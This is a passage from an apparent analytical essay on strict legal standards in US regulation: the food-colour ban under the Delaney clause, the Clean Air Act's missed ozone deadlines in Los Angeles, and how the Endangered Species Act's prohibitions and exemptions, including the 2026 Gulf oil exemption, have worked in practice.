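Congress left the clause in force for ordinary additives and colourings. In 1990 FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics because it had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, but the dye remained legal in sweets and medicines for another 35 years. Campaigners petitioned FDA in 2022, and in January 2025 the agency withdrew its approval, giving food makers until January 2027 to comply. FDA acted because the clause required it to, although it said that the tumours came from a hormonal process specific to rats and that it had no evidence of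 danger to people at the amounts they eat.

Red No. 3 illustrates both kinds of failure. FDA avoided applying the rule to food for decades, and when it finally did, it did not believe the ban would protect anyone.

### The case for a flat ban

Although Williams was reluctant, he thought Congress could reasonably have wanted an absolute rule. Cancer frightened people, and legislators believed that banning cancer-causing colourings would sacrifice almost nothing of value. Delaney said that colourings had no value except "eye appeal". If scientists later found a safe dose, Congress could change the law. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary in 1960, told Congress that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. He argued that people already faced many carcinogens they could not avoid, so the government should not let companies add more.

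A flat ban also saves the regulator from arguing over every small risk. Estimates of such risks depend on assumptions about dose and exposure that a company can dispute for years. An agency with discretion is also open to political pressure. According to congressional reports that Merrill cites, FDA's staff and commissioner were at first unwilling to approve the two dyes of 1986, and the White House budget office seems to have played a large part in changing their minds.

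But the ban did not prevent political pressure. The Justice Department reportedly pressed the commissioner to withdraw his finding that the dyes caused cancer, since that finding triggered the ban. When the law dictates the consequence of a finding, people who want a different result have more reason to interfere with the science.

The defence is strongest where substitutes are easy to find. After *Les v. Reilly*, a spokesman for California's farmers said growers could probably find other chemicals or other ways to control pests (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Food makers replacing Red No. 3 can use beet juice or other approved dyes. These substitutes mostly existed already, so the rule made firms switch more than invent. EPA's head, William Reilly, feared that some replacement pesticides would be more harmful than the originals.

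Sweeteners come closest to being a case of forced invention, but the case is weak. Aspartame reached American shops in 1981 and took much of saccharin's market, but a chemist had discovered it by accident in 1965, before FDA moved against either of the older sweeteners. The bans and warnings probably made aspartame more profitable to bring to market. Aspartame was not yet on sale when FDA proposed to ban saccharin in 1977, and Congress suspended the rule.

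## Air quality standards: missed deadlines and cleaner air

Congress suspended a ban to keep saccharin on the market, but when cities missed the national air quality standards, it extended the deadlines and kept the health test unchanged. Los Angeles has had more extra time than anywhere else and has never met any version of the ozone standard, yet its air is far cleaner than it was in 1970.

### From a number to a plan

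Once EPA sets a standard, each governor has up to a year to recommend which parts of the state meet it. EPA must designate every area in the country within two years of setting the standard. It must label an area "nonattainment" if pollution there exceeds the limit or if the area contributes to excessive pollution nearby.

A state with such an area must write a plan that lists its control measures and shows, usually with a computer model, that the air will meet the standard by the deadline. EPA approves or rejects the plan. If a state submits no plan, or a bad one, and does not fix the problem within 18 months, large new factories in the area must offset each ton they emit with two tons of cuts elsewhere. Six months later the state starts to lose federal highway money. EPA must also write its own plan within two years.

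These sanctions apply to states that fail to write a plan or to carry it out. A state that carries out its plan and still misses the standard has to write another, usually with a later deadline and stricter requirements. In the worst ozone areas, large polluters must also pay a fee on part of their emissions.

### Union Electric v. EPA

The 1970 Act allowed less time, giving states three years from the approval of their plans to meet the standards. Union Electric ran three coal-fired power plants around St Louis, where Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide. The company did not challenge the plan when EPA approved it in 1972. Instead, it obtained one-year variances from state and county agencies. Two had expired by May 1974, when EPA notified the company that its plants were breaking the limits. Union Electric then asked a court to overturn the approval, arguing that economic and technical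 problems had since made compliance impossible.

In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Justice Marshall noted that Congress had told EPA's Administrator to approve any state plan that met eight criteria, none of which mentioned feasibility. The House had wanted states to meet the health standards "within a reasonable time", but Congress adopted the Senate's fixed deadline. The Senate committee had written that existing polluters should comply "or be closed down". Marshall concluded that infeasibility was "wholly foreign" to EPA's review of a plan, so a court reviewing the approval could not consider it either. He added in a footnote that no plan is literally infeasible, because a plant can always shut down.

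EPA also could not object if a state set stricter limits than federal law required, even at the risk of losing an industry. It could reject a plan on feasibility grounds only if it found that the state could improve its air faster than it proposed.

After the ruling, Union Electric could still seek relief in several ways. A company could ask the state for a lenient limit or a variance, and in some states it could challenge a refusal in state court. The governor could ask EPA for more time. If EPA found a violation, it could order the firm to comply within a "reasonable" time, taking into account its good-faith efforts. Union Electric could therefore argue to Missouri that its limits were infeasible. If Missouri relaxed them, it would have to find the missing cuts elsewhere, a responsibility that a federal court reviewing EPA's approval did not have.

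The Court did not decide whether EPA must consider feasibility when it writes a plan itself. EPA had already faced that problem in Los Angeles.

### Petrol rationing in Los Angeles

Los Angeles lies in a basin where mountains and a layer of warm air overhead trap pollution. Sunlight turns hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides into ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The plan California submitted in 1972 did not show how the region would meet the federal limit. Wind carries much of Los Angeles's smog to the city of Riverside. Riverside and others sued EPA, and a federal court ordered the agency to propose a plan by 15 January 1973.

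EPA added up the pollution cuts it could expect from cleaner new cars, vehicle inspections and controls on industry and petrol vapour. The total fell far short of what the standard required, so the rest had to come from less driving. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA Administrator, who was also handling the carmakers' requests for a suspension, proposed to ration petrol from May to October and cut traffic by about 80%. He openly doubted that this could work, but he had no legal power to propose a plan that missed the standard.

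The region had little public transport, and residents and politicians were incredulous. In its final plan that November, EPA put off drastic rationing until 1977 and relied in the meantime on milder measures such as parking charges. Congress barred EPA from imposing parking charges in 1974, and EPA later dropped the rationing without trying it.

Almost nobody believed the government would carry out the rationing plan, which makes it an extreme case of low enforcement credibility. The plan also had little power to force new technology, because the burden would have fallen on drivers, who could not redesign their cars.

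### New deadlines in 1977 and 1990

By 1977 many other cities had missed the original deadline. Kramer's *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments* describes the 1970 approach as "all-or-nothing" because a factory had to either develop the necessary technology or shut down. That year Congress gave states until the end of 1982, or until the end of 1987 for ozone and carbon monoxide if they took extra steps such as inspecting vehicles. In 1979 EPA also relaxed the ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, saying the health evidence supported the higher number.

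Los Angeles missed the 1987 deadline as well. In 1989 the regional air agency adopted a three-tier plan for the next two decades. The first tier required only existing technology, the second relied on advances the agency expected, and the third depended on breakthroughs.

In 1990 Congress began classifying areas that violated the ozone standard by how bad their air was. Areas with worse air got more time to meet it but had to do more.

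| Class | Peak ozone, parts per million | Years to comply, from 1990 | Plants that count as major, tons emitted a year | Offset for each new ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.121 to 0.138 | 3 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 0.138 to 0.160 | 6 | 100 | 1.15 |
| Serious | 0.160 to 0.180 | 9 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Severe | 0.180 to 0.280 | 15 or 17 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Extreme | 0.280 and above | 20 | 10 | 1.5 |

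Los Angeles was the only area classified as extreme. The rules for major plants would have applied to a small factory emitting 12 tons a year there, but not in most other American cities.

Areas in the moderate class and above also had to cut hydrocarbon emissions by 15% within six years, and those in the worse classes had to cut them by about 3% a year after that. EPA could therefore judge an area's progress long before its final deadline. If an area missed that deadline, EPA generally moved it into the next higher class, and a state could volunteer for a higher class to get more time. Areas could still get extra time, but it now came with stricter requirements that EPA could realistically impose.

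### Counting on technology that does not exist

Congress also accepted that nobody knew how Los Angeles could meet the standard. Under section 182(e)(5) of the Act, EPA may approve a plan for an extreme area that relies on "new control techniques" which engineers have yet to develop. The state has to meet two conditions:

- it cannot rely on future technology for the cuts due in the first ten years after November 1990;
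- it must commit itself to backup measures, and submit them three years before the new technology is due, in case the technology falls short.

Planners call this part of a plan the black box. It lets a state promise a result while admitting that it does not know how to achieve it. But the black box binds only the state, so no firm has to invent anything, whereas a carmaker that missed the 1970 limits could not sell its cars. California can put some pressure on manufacturers through its own vehicle rules, if EPA grants a waiver. It cannot do the same for aircraft, ocean-going ships or new locomotives.

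The backup condition proved hard to enforce. Los Angeles had until June 2024 to meet the ozone limit that EPA set in 1997, and its plan relied heavily on the black box. The state submitted its backup measures at the end of 2019, but many of them were requests for the federal government to cut emissions from sources that the state could not regulate. EPA proposed to reject them in 2024, and the region missed the deadline. The state had a fair complaint that the federal government controlled much of the remaining pollution, though EPA could equally say that asking someone else to act is not a backup measure.

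An earlier attempt to make EPA fill the gap had also failed. Environmental groups won a court order that forced the agency to write its own plan for Los Angeles, and it issued one in February 1995. Congress cancelled it two months later.

### Los Angeles today

Los Angeles is still an extreme area. Its ozone peaks are about 50% above the current limit of 0.070 parts per million, which EPA set in 2015, and it exceeds that limit on more than 100 days in a typical year. It has until 2038 to comply. The regional agency calculated in 2022 that nitrogen oxides would have to fall 83% below their 2018 level, which would require zero-emission equipment almost everywhere it was feasible. Making that cut became harder in June 2025, when Congress cancelled the waivers for California's truck rules and its 2035 car rule.

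But the highest hourly ozone readings have fallen to roughly a third of their level around 1970. In 1977 the region had 121 days of first-stage smog alerts, which officials declared at 0.20 parts per million, and since 1999 it has had almost none. It has also met the national standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide. The number of people and cars grew substantially over the same period.

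Los Angeles has failed to meet the legal standards for half a century, and the law has kept changing to accommodate it. Even so, the region has made one of the larger improvements in air quality in the country since 1970.

### Results across the country

EPA's *Progress Cleaning the Air and Improving People's Health* reports that combined emissions of the six common pollutants and the chemicals that form them fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020. This figure adds up tons of very different substances, so carbon monoxide, which had by far the largest tonnage in 1970, heavily influences it. The concentrations that people breathe are a better guide to air quality.

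| Pollutant | Fall in national concentration by 2020 | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 91% | 1990 |
| Lead | 86% | 2010 |
| Carbon monoxide | 73% | 1990 |
| Nitrogen dioxide (annual) | 61% | 1990 |
| Fine particles (annual) | 41% | 2000 |
| Ozone | 25% | 1990 |

All 41 areas that had too much carbon monoxide in 1991 now meet the standard, and most of the country meets the lead standard. Ozone has improved least. It forms in the air from other pollutants and can drift for hundreds of miles, so a city cannot remove it by controlling a few local sources.

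EPA's yearly count of people living in counties where at least one pollutant exceeds a national limit has still ranged from about 80 million to 140 million in recent years. The count is a poor measure of progress because it rises when wildfire smoke spreads or when EPA tightens a limit without any change in the air. It also differs from the number of people in officially designated areas. For example, EPA has not yet designated any areas under the 2024 limit for fine particles, although dozens of counties exceed it.

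### Whether the standards did the work

A missed air quality standard can still drive progress because polluters rarely have to meet it directly. A factory in Los Angeles has to meet a limit on its own boiler or paint shop. The regional agency bases that limit partly on what equipment can do, so in practice the factory faces a feasibility standard. The ozone standard requires the agency to keep looking for more such limits, and each missed deadline leads to another plan and another round of rules. Firms that break these rules can expect to pay an ordinary penalty.

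Critics can reply that the air would have improved anyway, because of changes that did not require states to write plans. Carbon monoxide fell mainly because of the car standards, as EPA acknowledges, and lead fell mainly because EPA took it out of petrol. The acid rain programme of 1990, under which power plants trade permits, cut sulphur dioxide to protect lakes and forests. Much heavy industry also declined or moved abroad, and later cheap natural gas displaced coal.

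Economists have tried to separate these causes by comparing counties that EPA designated nonattainment with counties that met the standard. Both groups had the same new cars and national fuel rules, so faster improvement in the nonattainment counties suggests that local regulation made a difference. Vernon Henderson found in 1996 that ozone levels had improved more in those counties. Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone later found the same pattern in 1970s data on airborne particles. For sulphur dioxide, however, Greenstone concluded in 2004 that designation had played only a minor part in the decline.

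These comparisons can overstate or understate the standards' effect. Greenstone also estimated that nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987 relative to other counties. Some of that work probably moved to places with cleaner air, so part of the apparent improvement was pollution moving elsewhere. The method also misses the effect of any national rule that the standards prompted. In 2005 EPA ordered cuts in power-plant emissions that blew across state lines, partly to help downwind states meet the fine-particle standards. EPA calls this rule a major reason why almost all areas in the East met the 1997 and 2006 limits. A comparison of neighbouring counties would show almost none of that gain as an effect of the standards.

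The economic explanation looks weaker for recent decades. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found in 2018 that emissions of the main air pollutants from American manufacturing fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, even though output grew. Most of the fall came from factories emitting less per product, and little from a shift towards cleaner goods. They attributed the fall mainly to regulation, although they inferred its strictness from an economic model. Their study covers all regulation, so it cannot show how much the health-based standards contributed.

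The standards probably caused a real part of the decline in ozone and particle pollution, through state plans and the national rules that helped states comply. They deserve much less credit for the declines in carbon monoxide and lead.

### The 2026 order on fine particles

None of this process starts until EPA designates areas. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's 2024 fine-particle standard in June 2026. EPA had to designate areas for that standard by 7 February 2026 but designated none, and environmental groups, ten states and several local governments sued.

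EPA asked the court for another 18 months, including four for a first review of the states' recommendations and two for a final review and signature. It argued, in effect, that its own duty was infeasible, because the "unprecedentedly stringent" limit would stretch its analytical tools and require "significant innovation".

Judge Haywood Gilliam of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026). EPA, unlike Union Electric, was allowed to argue infeasibility, but because it had already broken the law, it bore an "especially heavy" burden of proof. The judge found that EPA had not explained what innovation it needed. The plaintiffs presented evidence that only 73 counties exceeded the limit and that states had already recommended designating 23 of those as nonattainment areas. Thousands of other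 counties were plainly within the limit. On 17 July he gave EPA until 6 February 2027, somewhat longer than the plaintiffs had wanted.

Smoke from Canadian wildfires covered much of the country that week, but EPA will base its decisions on air quality through 2025, as Guillén (2026) points out in *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations*. EPA still had not published any designations by 28 September, according to Jones (2026) in *EPA Court Deadlines For PM2.5 Designations*.

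The delay will probably do more harm than a year's wait suggests. Areas have until the end of the sixth calendar year after designation to meet the standard, so if designations take effect in 2027 instead of 2026, the deadline moves from the end of 2032 to the end of 2033. Until EPA designates an area, the state also has no duty to make existing plants there install reasonably available controls to meet the new limit. The plaintiffs asked the judge to make the designations effective immediately, but he found no clear duty in the Act that would let him do so.

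### Bills on attainability

Some members of Congress want EPA to consider whether areas can meet a standard before setting it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Clean Air and Economic Advancement Reform Act* (2025), or CLEAR Act, would let the Administrator consider "likely attainability" as a secondary factor when choosing among a range of levels that the Administrator finds would protect health with an adequate margin of safety.

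The bill could lead to weaker standards even though health would still define the range. For fine particles, most of EPA's advisory panel had recommended a limit of 8 to 10 micrograms, and an Administrator who accepted that range could have chosen 10 because more counties would reach it. The wider the range the Administrator finds, the more attainability could affect the choice. The bill also does not define attainability. Since any area could meet almost any limit on industrial pollution by closing its factories, as Marshall's footnote implies, judging what is "likely" would in practice require considering cost.

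Other parts of the bill would matter more to Los Angeles. The bill would let extreme areas rely on future technology without meeting either of the present conditions, and would stop requiring them to prepare contingency measures for ozone. States with the worst air would escape sanctions and fees if they could show they would have met the standard without pollution from outside the area, exceptional events such as wildfires, or vehicles beyond their control. Los Angeles could plausibly make that case. The ozone standard would still apply there, but with much less pressure to meet it. Supporters can answer that it is unfair to punish a region for emissions it has no power to reduce.

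The bill would also require each standard to be reviewed every ten years instead of every five. Hill Heat's *Markup of Anti-Clean Air Act, Anti-Environmental, and Other Bills* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 27 to 23 in January 2026. By about the middle of the year, the full House had not voted on it, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket.

Two related bills have advanced further in Congress. They would change which pollution counts when EPA decides whether an area meets the standard, without changing the level of the standard. One would exclude emissions from abroad, and passed the House by 220 to 208 on 16 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Excluding Foreign Emissions in Air Evaluations Passes House* (2026). The other would exclude more smoke from wildfires and from fires that land managers set to prevent larger ones. It passed by 220 to 198 on 22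 April, Bloomberg Government reported. Both then went to the Senate.

The attainability clause is at least ten years old. A U.S. House of Representatives (2016) committee report on a bill contains almost the same sentence, with "likely technological feasibility" in place of "likely attainability". The House passed that bill in 2016 and a similar one in 2017, but the Senate passed neither.

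## The Endangered Species Act: a prohibition and its exemptions

When cities missed the air quality standards, Congress gave them more time. The Endangered Species Act of 1973, by contrast, mostly forbids harm instead of requiring improvement by a deadline. Congress has softened it by adding exemptions, and officials have softened it by negotiating over individual projects and delaying decisions on whether to protect a species.

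### Two prohibitions

The Act protects a species only after the government lists it as endangered or as threatened, a less serious category. Officials must decide whether to list a species on biological grounds alone. The Fish and Wildlife Service is responsible for most species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service is responsible for most marine species.

Section 7 applies to federal agencies. The 1973 text required them to ensure that nothing they authorised, funded or carried out would jeopardise the continued existence of a listed species, or destroy or modify habitat that the government had declared critical to it. The present text is slightly looser, requiring only that an action be "not likely" to have those effects. Section 7 also affects private developers, since most large developments need a federal permit.

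Section 9 forbids anyone to "take" a listed animal. Congress defined "take" broadly enough to include harassing, harming, trapping and killing. Plants have no such protection, so they depend mainly on section 7. They make up 57% of listed American species, according to *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (2017). Li was then a vice president of Defenders of Wildlife, an advocacy group.

Section 7 is an absolute standard because it makes no allowance for cost, but it does not require zero risk. An action jeopardises a species if it appreciably reduces the species' chance of survival, so a project can kill some animals and still comply. Section 9 is stricter because it protects each animal.

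Congress softened section 9 in 1982 by allowing permits for incidental take, meaning harm that is a side effect of a lawful activity, if the applicant has a habitat conservation plan. Federal projects are also allowed to cause incidental take if they adopt measures to minimise it. In September 2026 the Trump administration moved to weaken the protection further by allowing accidental injuries and deaths, according to Common Dreams' *Conservationists Call Trump's Latest Endangered Species Policy 'All-Out War on America's Wildlife'* (2026).

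### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. It wanted to attract development to the shore of a new lake, improve flood control and feed extra water to a nearby hydroelectric plant. In August 1973 a zoologist, David Etnier, found the snail darter, a previously unknown three-inch fish, in the river. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later.

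The darter needs fast, clean water over gravel. TVA searched more than 60 other rivers and streams without finding any darters, and the lake would have covered the stretch of river where the only known population lived, perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 fish. The Secretary of the Interior listed the species in 1975 and declared that stretch its critical habitat. TVA moved some darters to another river, but the Fish and Wildlife Service said it might take 5 to 15 years to find out whether they could survive there.

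Local residents and conservationists sued to stop the dam. The trial judge agreed that it would probably endanger the fish but refused to intervene. TVA had spent $78 million and would lose $53 million of it if the dam was stopped, and he thought a court should not apply a new law to a nearly finished project when the result would be unreasonable. An appeals court reversed him in January 1977. It thought judges could not work out how much an agency must spend before a dam becomes worth more than a species.

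The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the dam by six votes to three in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). Congress had by then spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Burger acknowledged that it might seem "curious" to halt such a project for a small fish, but he found section 7 plain and without exceptions. Congress had left out the qualifying language of its earlier wildlife laws. The Court concluded that Congress had meant to stop and reverse the trend towards extinction, "whatever the cost".

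TVA's best argument was that Congress had kept paying for the dam after learning about the darter. Committees in both houses had written that the Act did not apply to projects so far along. The Court answered that a committee's opinion is not a law, and that a vote to fund an agency does not repeal another statute by implication. Justice Powell argued in dissent that section 7 covered only actions an agency was still deciding whether to take. Burger replied that closing the dam's gates was itself an action, and that Powell's reading would limit the law to projects still in planning.

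The Court left Congress to decide whether the fish was worth more than the dam. The judges in the food-additive cases did much the same when they told regulators to ask Congress for an exception.

### The Endangered Species Committee

Congress responded less than five months later by creating the Endangered Species Committee, according to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026). The committee is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can let a project go ahead even if it may wipe out a species. Its members include the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, and the heads of EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

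A federal agency, a state governor or a permit applicant can apply after one of the two wildlife services has found that a project would break section 7. The committee holds a hearing and may grant an exemption only on four findings, which Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee* (2026) sets out:

- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest;
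- it is of regional or national significance;
- neither the agency nor the applicant has made an irreversible commitment of resources.

The committee must also order measures to reduce the harm. The second finding replaces the absolute standard with something close to a cost-benefit standard, but only for the project in question. The fourth makes it harder for an agency to build first and then argue that stopping would waste money. In 1978 Congress also changed the general rule by requiring the government to study the economic impact whenever it proposes to designate critical habitat.

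Tellico was an early test of the new procedure, and the committee unanimously refused to exempt it. The dam's supporters immediately introduced legislation to abolish the committee and exempt the dam directly. As Li notes, the Supreme Court's ruling halted the project only temporarily. Providing an exemption procedure with demanding conditions did not stop the political pressure to finish the dam.

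Few others have sought an exemption. Li counted three meetings and two exemptions by 2017, and no application since 1992. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations* (2026) gives four earlier meetings. On either count, the committee met less than once a decade on average.

### The national security exemption of 2026

The Act has a second route to an exemption, which nobody had used before 2026. The committee "shall grant" one if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. On 31 March 2026, the committee unanimously exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico at the request of Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War.

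Hegseth argued that the country needed a reliable supply of oil and gas from the Gulf and that lawsuits under the Act threatened that supply. His request covered all exploration and development under the federal offshore programme. Several committee members pointed out that the law gave them no choice once he had made his finding. The committee therefore did not have to consider whether the industry had alternatives or whether the benefits outweighed the loss of a species.

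This exemption is much broader than the one for a single dam. It is also broader than the President's power to exempt plants from limits on toxic air pollutants, because it requires no finding that the necessary technology is unavailable.

The exemption has been hard to challenge. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked a federal court in Washington to stop the meeting, but the judge found that the court probably lacked jurisdiction. In June another judge dismissed a challenge to the marine agency's 2025 analysis of Gulf drilling because the exemption had made the challenge moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). In November the Washington court dismissed three suits against the exemption itself within eight days, and the exemption remained in effect (RTTNews, 2026, *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For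 Oil Drilling*).

The court dismissed those suits because only appeals courts may review the committee's decisions. Environmental groups had also filed petitions in the appeals courts, but later withdrew them. The remaining petitioners are oil and gas interests, according to the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026). They are asking the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the committee can attach wildlife-protection conditions to an exemption. That court has scheduled argument for 6 January 2027. The groups whose suits failed in Washington have 60 days to appeal.

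### How officials applied the prohibition

Congress created the committee because many members believed the Act left no room for compromise. Yaffee (1979), in *Prohibitive Policy and the Implementation of the Endangered Species Act*, found that officials had been compromising all along. His doctoral thesis draws on records of every listing and habitat decision from the end of 1973 to September 1978, as well as interviews, internal memos and five detailed cases.

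Officials had room to negotiate because the science was seldom clear. Biologists often could not tell how much habitat a species needed or whether a project would destroy it. The agency was also short of staff and dependent on Congress for its budget. Its managers could present a compromise as a biological judgment, which made the compromise hard for outsiders to challenge.

For example, an expert working for the Fish and Wildlife Service recommended protecting the Houston toad's habitat in two rural Texas counties and in Harris County, which includes Houston. Officials in Washington wrote that the Harris County areas posed "serious difficulties". After newspapers had mocked the idea of a toad halting the city's growth, a team of biologists reviewed nine proposed sites and recommended seven, five of them in Harris County. The agency designated only the two rural sites, where it knew of no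 federal project that would be affected. Surveyors later heard no toads at the Houston sites, and Yaffee could not tell whether the agency had left out the Harris County sites because of politics or because of the definition of critical habitat.

In Maine, the Army Corps of Engineers planned a $650 million hydroelectric project that would flood 40% of the known Furbish louseworts, a rare plant. The Fish and Wildlife Service accepted a plan to establish new colonies elsewhere, though it had refused much the same solution for the snail darter. It also decided not to designate critical habitat for the plant, which removed one ground on which opponents could have sued.

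Some bargains gave the species more protection. The Grayrocks dam and its power station, a $1.6 billion project, would have reduced the flow of the Platte River about 275 miles downstream, where whooping cranes rest. After the National Wildlife Federation and the state of Nebraska won a temporary injunction, the developers guaranteed a minimum flow and set up a fund to buy water rights and habitat.

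Yaffee concluded that a prohibition works mainly by changing the parties' bargaining positions. An older law, the Fish and Wildlife Coordination Act of 1934, required agencies to consider wildlife when they planned water projects, but government auditors found that they had not carried it out effectively. Section 7 gave the same agencies a reason to negotiate because a member of the public could sue and stop the project. The Fish and Wildlife Service also had a reason to settle because it feared that Congress would weaken the Endangered Species Act if the Service blocked too many projects.

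On this account, developers change their projects mainly because they fear a court order, so credible enforcement matters even if courts rarely issue one. Lynn Greenwalt, the head of the Fish and Wildlife Service, warned Congress in 1978 that developers would be reluctant to make even small changes if they saw a chance of an exemption. But blocking a project in court could also provoke a backlash. TVA had refused any compromise except moving the fish, and the resulting court victory for the darter led directly to the exemption procedure.

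Yaffee chose his cases to illustrate his argument, so they cannot show how often political pressure changed a decision. His figures on consultation, the process by which agencies check their projects with the wildlife services, are also weak. The Fish and Wildlife Service estimated that 4,500 consultations took place in fiscal 1977 and that only three conflicts went to court. But the Service counted short telephone calls, and researchers at Wayne State University could document only 215 cases. One of those researchers had represented the opponents of the Tellico Dam.

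### How often consultation stops a project

Consultation usually begins informally, and it ends there if the wildlife agency agrees that the project is unlikely to harm a listed species. Otherwise the wildlife agency writes a formal opinion. If it finds that the project is likely to jeopardize the species' survival, it must suggest alternatives that would avoid this, and its regulations require these to be economically and technically feasible. If no such alternative exists, the project cannot lawfully go ahead without an exemption. Feasibility therefore limits which alternatives the agency can suggest, but the prohibition itself remains absolute.

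Clark (2016), writing for Defenders of Wildlife, gives figures for the earliest period, and Li summarises a count for 1987–91. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined every consultation that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, did the same for the marine agency.

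| Agency and period | Consultations | Jeopardy findings | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1979–81 | 10,762 | 173 | 2 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1987–91 | 73,560 | 350 | 18 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008–15 | 88,290 | 2 | 0 |
| National Marine Fisheries Service, 2000–17 | 24,893 | 72 | 0 |

Even in the strictest of these periods, consultation stopped about one project in 4,000. Consultation was also usually quick. Between 2008 and 2015, the median informal consultation took 13 days and the median formal one took 62, although a fifth of formal consultations exceeded the 135-day limit.

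The Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy in 1.6% of cases in the first period and 0.002% in the third, a fall that is harder to interpret. Li thinks agencies learned to design less harmful projects before asking for an opinion, but he doubts that this explains the whole fall, because some later projects were highly controversial. He suspects that political pressure and tight budgets led the Service to approve projects that it should have changed further.

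The marine agency found jeopardy more than a hundred times as often in roughly the same years, possibly because salmon and whales face more dangerous projects. But when reviewers checked over 120 consultations against the two agencies' own handbook, the marine agency's work scored significantly higher, which gives Li's suspicion some support.

Expert review seems to catch mistakes. Evans and colleagues compared agencies' initial assessments of their own projects with the marine agency's conclusions. The two agreed 79% of the time. When they disagreed, the agency proposing the project had usually underestimated the harm. In 22 consultations, the proposing agency had considered harm unlikely, but the marine agency found that the project would jeopardise a species. These disagreements show mistakes by the proposing agencies only if the marine agency was right, which is a reasonable assumption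 but not certain.

All of these counts come from people at Defenders of Wildlife or from work they cite, and the group has an interest in showing that the Act is not a burden. Critics have accepted the main numbers but dispute that they show this. A published reply, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, argues that the numbers contain no information about economic impact. The objection is fair, because the counts treat a project approved after an expensive redesign as one that went ahead, and they omit projects that developers abandoned before applying.

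The figures also do not show whether the Act saves species. Some well-known species, such as the bald eagle, have recovered since 1973, but Evans and colleagues could not measure how consultation had affected the species in their data.

An absolute standard for wildlife does not always lead to negotiation. Dutch courts enforced the European Habitats Directive against the government during the country's nitrogen crisis, and permits stalled. The American record of negotiation is probably due as much to officials who wanted to settle as to the wording of the Act.

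### Delay in listing

Neither prohibition applies until the government lists a species, so officials can avoid a conflict by delaying the listing. EPA similarly kept toxic air pollutants off its list.

The Fish and Wildlife Service estimated in the 1970s that it needed 255 days to list a species after receiving a petition. Yaffee found that listing took about two years, and that full protection could take three because the agency often designated critical habitat later. The 1973 Act had widened the law to cover plants, invertebrates and threatened species, and staff had more than doubled. Yet the government listed only 269 species in nearly five years, about the same yearly rate as before, and a few unusual bulk listings accounted for half of that total.

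Some of the delay was ordinary caution. The programme's manager said he wanted firm legal precedents before risking a hard confrontation. Some of it was carelessness. The agency left the Marianas mallard out of a 1976 listing because it had forgotten to notify the governor, then took another nine months to add the bird, by which time between two and 25 were left.

Commercial interests also influenced listing decisions. Officials proposed listing two species of sea turtle in December 1973 but did not list them until 1978. Meanwhile, the two wildlife agencies disputed which of them was responsible, and fishing and turtle-farming businesses had a stake in the result. The agencies used the "threatened" category partly because it allowed exceptions that an endangered listing would not.

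Delay could also hurt landowners. A lawyer testified to Congress that while the government studied the Houston toad, owners of land that might become critical habitat struggled to sell it or build on it. If the government had quickly decided to protect the land, they would at least have known its status.

Environmental groups could sue. The first proposal of critical habitat, for the Mississippi sandhill crane, came only after a lawsuit over a motorway through its nesting grounds. But lawsuits take time and money, and obscure species attract fewer supporters.

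The Trump administration has proposed four rule changes that would make it easier to consider economics when deciding whether and how to protect a species, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026). Officials could then openly consider cost, which, on Yaffee's evidence, had long played a hidden role at this stage.

### Whether the Act forces technology

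Developers can comply with Section 7 more easily than manufacturers could comply with the 1970 car standards. In the 1970s agencies moved projects, lengthened a discharge pipe, changed flight paths by season, put up fences, screened water intakes and dumped dredged mud elsewhere. They could do all of this with existing equipment. The highway builders in Mississippi settled the crane dispute by agreeing to buy 1,840 acres around a junction to keep them undeveloped.

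Under the rule on alternatives, the wildlife agency can suggest only changes that are already feasible, so it cannot tell a developer to invent something. A developer with no feasible alternative has a strong reason to look for one, but few have been in that position. Each conflict also concerns a particular place and species, so a supplier has little prospect of selling the same solution many times.

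Turtle excluder devices, which let sea turtles escape from shrimp nets, are a better candidate for technology forcing. Every boat in a fishery can use the same device, as every car could use a catalytic converter. The government required shrimpers to fit them despite strong resistance. Because the rule concerned how people fished, shrimpers could not comply by moving a project or buying land elsewhere.

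## The dispute over strict goals and achievable ones

Officials applied few of these strict laws as Congress wrote them. Some scholars conclude that legislatures should demand only what regulators can deliver. Others think the laws achieved what they did because they began with a demand that almost nobody expected firms to meet in full.

### Overregulation and underregulation

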